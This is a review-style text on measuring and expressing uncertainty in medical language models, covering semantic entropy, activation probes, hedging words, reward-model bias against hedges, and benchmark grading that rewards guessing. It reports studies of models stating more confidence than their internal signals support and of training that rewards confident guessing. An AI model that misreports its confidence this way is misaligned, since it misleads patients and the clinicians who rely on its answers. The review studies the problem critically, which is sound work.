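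Grouping answers by meaning can make a model look uncertain when it isn't. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service began, some replies gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the replies fell into separate groups. "Pulmonary embolism" and "pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe" would split the same way. Whether that difference matters depends on the clinical decision, which the entailment check doesn't take into account.

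Semantic entropy becomes less informative as answers get longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that longer replies fall into more groups. Once every reply forms its own group, the entropy is the same whatever the replies contain, so ten detailed replies would score 2.30 whether they were about a cold or chest pain. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by splitting a long answer into separate claims. A model writes questions that each claim would answer, the original model answers each question three more times, and the entropy for each claim is calculated from those answers and the claim itself. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each one was true. *SeSE* (2025) points out that the procedure adds assumptions and computation. A reply with twelve claims and two questions for each would need 72 extra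 answers before any could be compared.

In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) estimated uncertainty word by word without generating new text. They used 200 hospital discharge summaries, half written by doctors and half by a language model, in which medical experts had marked every statement that the patient's record didn't support. They ran each summary through a model twice, once with the record and once without it. If the record makes a word much more probable, the record presumably supports it. A classifier trained on these differences in probability and other internal measurements distinguished unsupported from supported words with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94. An adapted form of semantic entropy scored 0.54 to 0.64 and took over 15 times as long.

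That comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on the experts' marks, while semantic entropy had no training. Only 2% to 7% of the text was unsupported, so even with a high AUROC there are many false alarms. The method also checks a summary only against the record, so one that copied a wrong diagnosis from it would pass.

### Errors that repeat

No method based on repeated samples can detect an error that the model makes every time. If a woman has a tear in her aorta and all ten replies name pulmonary embolism, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if they were right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and counts one when 15 extra samples all repeat the meaning of a wrong answer. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they would give the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch answers that are wrong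 and arbitrary, such as when a model sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a closely related wrong one. They say explicitly that it does not catch misconceptions the model picked up in training.

Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, can in principle catch some of these errors. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe can then score a new question in a single run, often before the model has written a word. Because it learns from an answer key rather than from agreement among the model's answers, it may detect an error that the model makes every time. Training it requires marked answers, and using it requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial chatbots. *Semantic Entropy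 Probes* (2024) removes the need for marked answers by training the probe to predict semantic entropy instead, but such a probe would presumably miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Probes also depend heavily on their training questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a classifier of this type averaged 0.69 and did worse on question sets it hadn't seen in training. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it doesn't have this problem.

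### Comparisons on clinical questions

One of the few comparisons of uncertainty measures on open-ended clinical questions tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on up to 723 questions. The questions came from US licensing exams with the answer options removed, case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and cases that physicians wrote for the study. Two physicians marked each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement among 15 sampled answers was usually the best way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its top AUROC for each model ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 on diagnosis and from 0.56 to 0.75 on treatment. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

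Treatment may be harder because two different plans can both be acceptable, so samples can disagree without either being wrong. How agreement was measured also mattered. Comparing answers by numerical closeness gave the best discrimination but poor calibration, because nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers discriminated slightly less well but gave a figure closer to the real accuracy. Testoni and Calixto later got a similar ranking, with semantic entropy ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence. Their models wrote out full answers but also picked from four options. The study grouped answers by the option picked, so it avoided the hardest step, which is grouping free-text answers by meaning.

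Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used the measure as a filter. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 706 questions about medical images in their own words, 15 times each, and the system refused any question whose entropy was above a cut-off. For GPT-4o, the stricter cut-off raised accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, with 334 questions answered. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%, with 499 answered. (The paper prints 63.8% for GPT-4.1, but its own gain of 13.5 points and its results for each dataset give 68.3%.)

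The averages don't show which questions the filter removed. About half of the questions asked for the type of scan, its plane, or the organ shown, and the rest asked for an abnormality or a diagnosis. The table regroups the published results by these two types of question.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy on all | Number answered after filtering | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan type, plane or organ (375) | GPT-4o | 74% | 294 | 81% |
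| Scan type, plane or organ (375) | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 342 | 82% |
| Abnormality or diagnosis (331) | GPT-4o | 26% | 40 | 45% |
| Abnormality or diagnosis (331) | GPT-4.1 | 26% | 157 | 38% |

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from dropping the diagnostic questions. Refusing all 331 of them, without measuring uncertainty, would have given 74% accuracy on the other 375, which is close to the filter's accuracy and covers more questions. For GPT-4.1, the same rule would have given 80% accuracy, which is higher than the filter's but covers fewer questions. The filter does help within the diagnostic group, but most of the diagnoses that passed it were still wrong. On one set of abnormality questions, GPT-4.1 answered 31 consistently enough to pass the filter and got 3 of them right. In another example, all 15 of GPT-4o's samples gave the same wrong type of scan, so the entropy was 0.

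The stricter cut-off also lets the system answer when its samples disagree substantially. Wienholt and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which turn the 0.90 nats of the chest-pain example into 0.39, above their cut-off of 0.3. But if 15 samples split nine to six between two diagnoses, the score is 0.29 and the system answers. In a preprint of the study, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) estimate that the method costs about $0.72 a question and takes about six seconds when the calls run in parallel. Checking which answers matched accounted for $0.61 of the cost, because 15 answers require 210 checks.

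*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 94 ultrasound cases. The cases had answer options, so the study shows which signals still work in recent models but not how to handle free text. Each model answered every case 20 times and rated its confidence each time. The hybrid score multiplies an answer's share of the 20 replies by its average stated confidence, so an answer that came up 12 times at an average confidence of 80% scores 48. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores.

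| Model | Stated confidence, first reply | Share of replies that agree | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the most reliable. But with 94 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the hybrid's lead of 0.01 to 0.05 over simple agreement could easily be chance. Gemini's single rating of its own confidence was nearly useless for identifying the cases it got wrong, while its repeated answers were much more informative. For Claude, one rating did at least as well as 20 samples, so sampling isn't always worth the money.

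### Whether the doubt is present but unstated

Gemini's result looks like suppressed uncertainty, because its replies vary but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this mismatch inside three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same questions 50 times to measure how often it was right, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. For groups of questions, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The signal was weaker for individual questions, where the probe explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the models stated when asked for it.

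Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models carry information about their likely accuracy that is not reflected in the text they generate.

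That conclusion is plausible, but the angle alone is weak evidence for it, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to a right angle. Readings along two perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together if the activations vary along both at once. The researchers addressed part of this by comparing sets of ten directions, and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones. The result also depends on the method. When they instead took the difference between average activations for high and low values, the cosine reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same reply. Asking for the solution and the rating together therefore seems to make the rating worse, which matters because many studies, including the ultrasound one, collect both in one reply.

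Better evidence comes from steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding the stated-confidence direction raised Llama's average confidence on one general-knowledge test from 49% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 19%, so the direction does control the confidence the model states. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the amount of steering for each question. On mathematics problems, this cut Mistral's expected calibration error from 35 points to 3 and Llama's from 15 to 4. Each steered rating averages 50 samples and contains no information beyond the probe's, so a hospital could more simply display the probe's estimate. The experiment still shows that the missing information was available in the model.

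In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes also beat stated confidence in all three domains tested, and they nearly halved the calibration error on factual recall and logic. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds that stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, while a probe can detect that the computation behind the output uses corrupted input.

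None of this identifies raters as the cause. Miao and Ungar's main results come from base models, whose stated confidence was poorly calibrated even without preference training. The tuned versions were more overconfident. Steering directions taken from the base models still changed the tuned models' stated confidence, which Miao and Ungar take as a hint that tuning leaves the internal accuracy signal in place. But those directions control stated confidence, so the test shows only that this control survives tuning, not that the accuracy signal does.

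### Hedging words as a measure of confidence

A model might use "perhaps" in its own way but consistently, so a reader could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. They measured a model's internal confidence in each sentence by drawing further answers and calculating the share that didn't contradict it. Averaging this confidence over all of a model's sentences with "perhaps" gives its mean confidence when it uses the word.

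The values were fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets. For GPT-5, the value learned for a hedge on one set was off by 11 points on new questions from the same set and by 26 points on other sets. Different hedges also had similar values, so choosing "possibly" over "probably" conveyed little. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across question sets when the ranking included unhedged sentences as a separate category. Excluding those sentences lowered the correlation between sets from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

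Readers can therefore learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but much less from the particular word. Hedges may be less informative in everyday use, because the models in this test had instructions to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models otherwise tend to leave hedges out or use them where they don't match the spread of their answers. Liu and Cohan also measure internal confidence by how much a model's repeated answers agree, so an error that the model makes every time counts as high confidence, and stating it without a hedge counts as faithful.

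### How far these results hold in medicine

Miao and Ungar used tests of mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and general knowledge, and only a few subjects in the general knowledge test were medical. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) has the closest medical test. It paired each of 500 US medical licensing questions with a right and a wrong answer, then trained probes on the activations of four small open models to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.775, so medical knowledge leaves a usable signal in the activations.

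The probes beat sample consistency by 6 to 11 points, but that margin probably overstates their advantage. The researchers drew only three samples per question and used the test questions to pick the best layer for each probe. On the two larger models, P(True) did about as well as the probe, so the probability of "yes" carried much of the same signal.

The signal fell by only 0.03 when the medical specialty changed, and by about 0.10 when the same questions were put in a patient's words, clinical shorthand or slang. On Indian entrance-exam questions it fell by 0.21 and was often close to chance. Rewriting some of those questions in the American style didn't help, so Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the wrong options were written. On 84 real questions that members of the public posted online, the probes reached 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger models but only 0.61 and 0.54 on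 the smaller ones. The raw scores were also badly calibrated, with an average error of 34 points. A hospital would have to retrain and recalibrate such a probe on its own cases, using marked answers.

Even in these tests, the probe was applied to a short answer that someone had supplied. It has not been tested on a model's own long reply to a patient, where one sentence is right and the next is wrong.

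The medical evidence on hedging words concerns uncertainty already stated in the source text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether language models preserve the degree of certainty in clinical documents they process. The models' output was fluent and factually faithful but changed how certain the facts sounded, and explicit instructions to preserve the uncertainty didn't fully prevent this. If a radiologist writes "possible embolism" and a model shortens it to "embolism" in a summary, the doubt can be found in the original report without measuring the model's internal confidence, but a patient who sees only the summary can't know it was there.

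## Experiments on reward models and preference training

Researchers have to examine the training itself to find out whether raters cause models to leave out uncertainty. They have tested reward models, and language models before and after preference training, but these were mostly general-purpose models tested on trivia, school mathematics and exam questions.

### How a small preference can remove most hedges

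Suppose a model hedges half of its answers to health questions, and the hedged and plain versions have the same medical content. Raters who see both versions pick the plain one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain version then earns a higher reward by

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Developers train the model to earn more reward, but they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the same probability for the trained model, training maximises

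$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original, and the weight β sets how much that costs. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It cancels when we divide the plain version's probability by the hedged version's:

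$$\frac{\pi(\text{plain})}{\pi(\text{hedged})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times e^{\Delta/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, this ratio is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so hedged answers fall from 50% of the total to about 2% (1 in 59). DPO is designed to reach the same result. It rearranges the same equation to express the reward as β ln(π/π₀), then fits that expression to the raters' choices.

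The table shows the share of answers that the model still hedges after training, for different preferences and penalty weights.

| Raters who pick the plain version | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 43% | 31% |
| 55% | 45% | 34% | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 21% | 2% |

With a weight of 1, the model ends up hedging exactly as often as raters prefer the hedge, but with smaller weights it exaggerates their preference. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and say it is typical of models after RLHF or DPO. The smaller weights are realistic, at least for DPO. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, used 0.1 to train a small medical model, and *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) reports using 0.3.

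The calculation assumes that the two versions are the only possible answers, that the reward model learns the 60% preference exactly, and that training continues to the optimum, though real training may stop well short of it. It also assumes that raters dislike hedges equally on right and wrong answers, which probably matters most in medicine. If raters could spot wrong answers and preferred the hedged version of those, training would remove hedges mainly from right answers, and the remaining hedges would be more informative to patients. This would require raters who can judge the medical content.

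### Raters' choices and early reward models

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues measured raters' preferences in four public datasets of paired answers used to train an open reward model. Raters disfavoured expressions of doubt (hedges) but did not favour expressions of certainty (boosters), such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and boosters in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones, but they also chose plain answers 9% more often than boosted ones.

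This preference is weaker than 60%. With β = 0.1, the formula leaves 14% of answers hedged if "9% less often" means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, and 30% if it means odds of 1.09 to 1. Either would be a large drop from 50%. But the answers in these pairs also differed in content, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers because their content was worse. One of the datasets is synthetic, so its labels may not come from people.

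The reward model's bias was much stronger than the raters'. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with responses in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged statements means that a rater would pick the plain one more than 99% of the time, far more often than the actual raters did. Part of the difference may come from the test, since such short responses are probably unlike most of the training data. The result still suggests that measuring raters' preferences isn't enough to predict what a reward model will do.

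Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers that state a high numerical confidence score. They took chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and added a line with either a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high score, even when the dataset marked that answer as rejected. When the chosen answer had a low score and the rejected answer had a high one, the models picked the rejected answer far more often than they did without scores.

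Leng and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high confidence, but a bias against low confidence would produce the same result, because they compared high scores only with low ones and never with the same answer unscored. A bias against low confidence would also fit what Zhou and colleagues found in the raters' choices.

### Hedged answers in current reward models

Developers have since built better reward models with more carefully selected data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard at the time. Four were recent, and the fifth was the 2023 model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. For questions on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, the researchers compared "The answer is" followed by an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the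 same answer.

Fein and colleagues propose that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The models they tested often broke this order. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Same loss after the fix |
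|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |

The oldest model lost the least accuracy, probably because it was already close to guessing. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top model on the leaderboard, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one in only 46% of comparisons on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which is worse than chance. When both versions were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher just 2.4% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of questions, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

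The reward models also gave higher scores to unhedged answers on questions the models got wrong. On the MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a wrong answer above the right one, it still scored the right answer higher without a hedge than with one 98.6% of the time. A language model trained on these scores would lose reward for hedging whether or not the question was hard.

The fix removes one direction from the reward model's activations:

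1. Run the reward model on many pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, and record the activations of its last layer at the end of each answer.
2. Subtract the average for plain answers from the average for hedged ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that represents hedging.
3. For each new answer with activations $h$, subtract the part that lies along this direction, leaving $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, and calculate the reward from what remains.

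This eliminated nearly all of the accuracy loss. (In the table, a negative loss means that hedging the right answer slightly helped.) Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the public test, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models didn't simply favour hedges. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the plain version of the right answer 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 34% when it hadn't. The model seems to have had useful information about which questions it could judge, which the penalty on hedges had hidden.

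Applying the same method to stated confidence gave less consistent results. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between this preference and the model's ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Those directions apparently carried real information in Skywork-Llama-8B, which was better calibrated to begin with, and removing half as much did no harm.

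The researchers did not train a language model with the hedging fix, so the fix's effect on a model's answers is unknown. They also built and tested it mainly with a single hedge. On more varied answers, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected reward models preferred responses expressing more uncertainty, which suggests the fix generalises. But more uncertainty isn't always better. The man with anaemia and weight loss can do little with "I'm not entirely sure", but he can learn from "iron deficiency doesn't explain the weight loss" why he needs more tests. A reward model that stopped penalising both statements would still need a way to favour the more useful one.

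### Stated confidence before and after training

A biased reward model should produce a biased language model, but other parts of training could weaken the effect. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and one with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version used more boosters. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't show which caused the change.

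RLHF led to more boosters even though raters didn't favour them. Most of the prompts in this test asked the models to express their certainty. When a model has to do that and the reward model scores hedges lowest, a booster is the better choice. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt, so the more relevant prediction for everyday use is that a model will state its answer plainly.

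Leng and colleagues compared two open models before and after preference training. After answering a commonsense question, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models used a broad range of scores before preference training and gave mostly high ones afterward. This happened with both RLHF and DPO, so the effect doesn't require a separate reward model.

Higher confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with standard RLHF and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, although they write that RLHF made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B, the changes were mostly small and went both ways. On school mathematics with reasoning, Llama3-8B's error fell from 44 points to 26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. These figures imply that the model stated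 close to 100% confidence before and after RLHF, so the error fell only because accuracy rose.

Two changes to training reduced the error further. The first trains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. The second adjusts the reward during training so that stating high confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above the recent average. On the common-sense questions, without reasoning, the second change cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 17 points to 5, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model's average confidence moved closer to its actual accuracy, but its confidence scores still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

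### Calibration lost in token probabilities, and restored

Preference training can also affect a model's internal signal of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. These probabilities were close to the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning and much further from it afterwards.

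If a model gives 60% to the right option and 40% to another before preference training, and 95% and 5% afterwards, some of the doubt has disappeared from the token probabilities as well as from the text. This complicates the explanation that training on raters' preferences suppresses uncertainty, which usually assumes that the doubt is still inside the model. The ranking of answers may still reflect that doubt, since less reliable answers can still have lower probabilities, but the probabilities no longer match the model's accuracy.

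Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one, by their account, with RLHF. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with answers and tested it on 2,000 others. Some of the questions came from MedMCQA, the Indian medical exam collection, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately. Calibration error fell from 14–20 points to 2–7 points, and accuracy rose slightly. The error also fell in all four models on science questions from a collection not used for fine-tuning, for example from 13 points to 4 in Mistral-7B.

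These results show that the loss of calibration is reversible, but not how common it is, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately picked models that were notably poorly calibrated. They left out the official version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods more cleanly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same benchmark questions in three ways. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option or, for open questions, as P(True), the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is right.

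| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their summary that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable. The table supports this only for DPO's AUROC, since calibration error fell with all three methods. They attribute the smaller reductions to higher accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning did restore calibration much better than the other two methods.

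They attribute the difference to what each method optimises. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match how often each answer occurs in the data, so if similar questions have answer A 70% of the time, the model does best by giving A a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning rewards the better answer, so a model gets the most reward by choosing it every time, even if it is only slightly better. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with a similar result. The probabilities would still become more extreme if an answer key, rather than raters, supplied the same rewards.

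The extreme probabilities make it hard for software to decide which answers need checking. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence was below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those two values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. A hospital that wanted a clinician to review about half of a model's answers could set such a cut-off only with the fine-tuned version.

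### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain overconfident answers without appealing to raters' preferences. They first argue that a model trained on text will inevitably make some errors, even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

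This explains why models make errors, but not why they don't say "I don't know" instead. Later training could teach them to, and preference training does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers measure progress. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

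Under this grading, a model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero, so tuning a model for such scores trains it to guess.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

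$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, we set $t = k/(1+k)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of 67%.) Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to iron deficiency as the cause of the man's anaemia. At a threshold of 50%, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At 75%, answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain.

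Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, its value can determine whether a model that often abstains scores higher than one that usually guesses. They also want the main benchmarks to include penalties for wrong answers, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing. They say the penalty would ideally reflect the harm an error causes, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on how the model is used. It may be more feasible in medicine, where a panel of doctors could set a higher threshold for a drug dose than for the name of a rash.

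The penalty only affects whether a model answers or abstains. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and neither earns any reward for telling the patient how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes scoring the stated probability as well, which would reward the models for reporting that difference.

Kalai and colleagues' proof about incentives is sound, but they didn't train the same model under both kinds of grading to measure how much its behaviour changed. They also don't rule out an effect of raters. The two explanations are compatible, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives both, saying that raters often prefer confident answers and that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing.

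Benchmark grading better explains why models answer instead of abstaining, while reward models better explain why they drop hedges. On a multiple-choice test, "C, but I'm not sure" earns the same point as "C", so the grading discourages abstention but not hedging. A reward model that scores plain wording higher does discourage hedging. If this is right, new benchmark penalties would mainly produce more replies of "I don't know", and developers would still have to correct the reward model to get more hedged answers.

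### How little of this concerns medical models

Almost all of these experiments used general reward models and general questions. Developers have trained several medical models on preferences, but most published comparisons measure something other than expressed uncertainty. *Empathy by Design* (2025) reports that DPO improved the accuracy and emotional tone of models that talk to caregivers. For *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), researchers rewrote doctors' replies to be more soothing, then used DPO with the rewrites as preferred answers and the originals as rejected ones. A soothing rewrite could easily omit a doctor's warning that the cause is still unclear, so such training might reduce expressions of doubt even if no rater objected to them.

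The DPO study by Rahman and colleagues, from July 2026, measured the internal signal in a model with only 0.1 billion parameters before and after training. They first fine-tuned the model on medical exam questions, then used DPO with the right option as the preferred answer and each wrong option as a rejected one. The average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew 5.2-fold, from 0.10 to 0.54, which corresponds to odds in favour of the right answer over a wrong one rising from about 1.1 to 1 to 1.7 to 1. Average accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

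Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly sharpened distinctions the model could already make, which fits the explanation by Xie and colleagues. The study didn't measure calibration or hedging, so it doesn't show that the model became overconfident. If the model's probabilities were too even at the start, sharpening them could have improved calibration. The preferences came from an answer key, so the study also provides no evidence about raters.

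Work on medical images offers another partial comparison. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) reports that one part of its training method lowered the average uncertainty score of correctly identified findings in chest X-ray reports from 0.51 to 0.28. That drop is desirable, but if the score fell just as much for incorrect findings, radiologists could not use it any better than before to decide which findings to check.

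In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical answers to study harmful advice. To keep hedging from influencing the result, they used chosen and rejected answers with almost the same number of hedging words, averaging 5.8 and 5.9 respectively. This precaution was sensible for their purpose, but it means the experiment can't show how a medical reward model treats hedges.

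No study seems to have isolated the effect of raters on hedging in a clinical model. An experiment could do this by training two copies of the same medical model on pairs of answers that differ only in how much doubt they express. One copy would learn from the raters' real choices and the other from randomly assigned ones. If the copy trained on real choices hedged less in cases where its internal signal still indicated doubt, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with patients and then physicians as raters would show whether the raters' medical training changes the outcome.

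## Experiments with patients and the public

Researchers have tested two links in the explanation on people without medical training: that raters prefer confident answers, and that users rely on them even when they are wrong. But they have measured four different outcomes, and a result for one often doesn't hold for another:

- A rating is a judgment of the answer, such as how satisfying it is or whether it is better than another answer.
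- Trust is an attitude towards the source, such as believing it is competent or wanting to use it again.
- Reliance is what people do with the answer, such as accepting it or checking it elsewhere.
- Accuracy is whether the person's final decision is right.

Preference training uses only ratings and does not account for patients' decisions, even though the harm to patients depends on those decisions. Suppose the man with anaemia and weight loss reads the confident reply that tells him to take iron. He might rate it highly and trust the chatbot, yet still see his doctor because his wife insists. His rating would reward a bad answer even though he made the right decision.

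### Doubt expressed by doctors

The oldest evidence concerns human doctors and dates from 2002, when Ogden and colleagues gave questionnaires to 66 general practitioners and 550 patients in south-east England (described in a review by Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021, *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*). The patients rated how 14 signs of doubt, six things a doctor might say and eight a doctor might do, would affect their confidence in the doctor. Remarks such as "Let's see what happens" lowered confidence most, and by more than the doctors expected. Looking something up in a book or on a computer was harmless or even helpful, but asking a nurse for advice lowered confidence. The patients who reacted most negatively tended to be younger, of lower social class and newer to their doctor.

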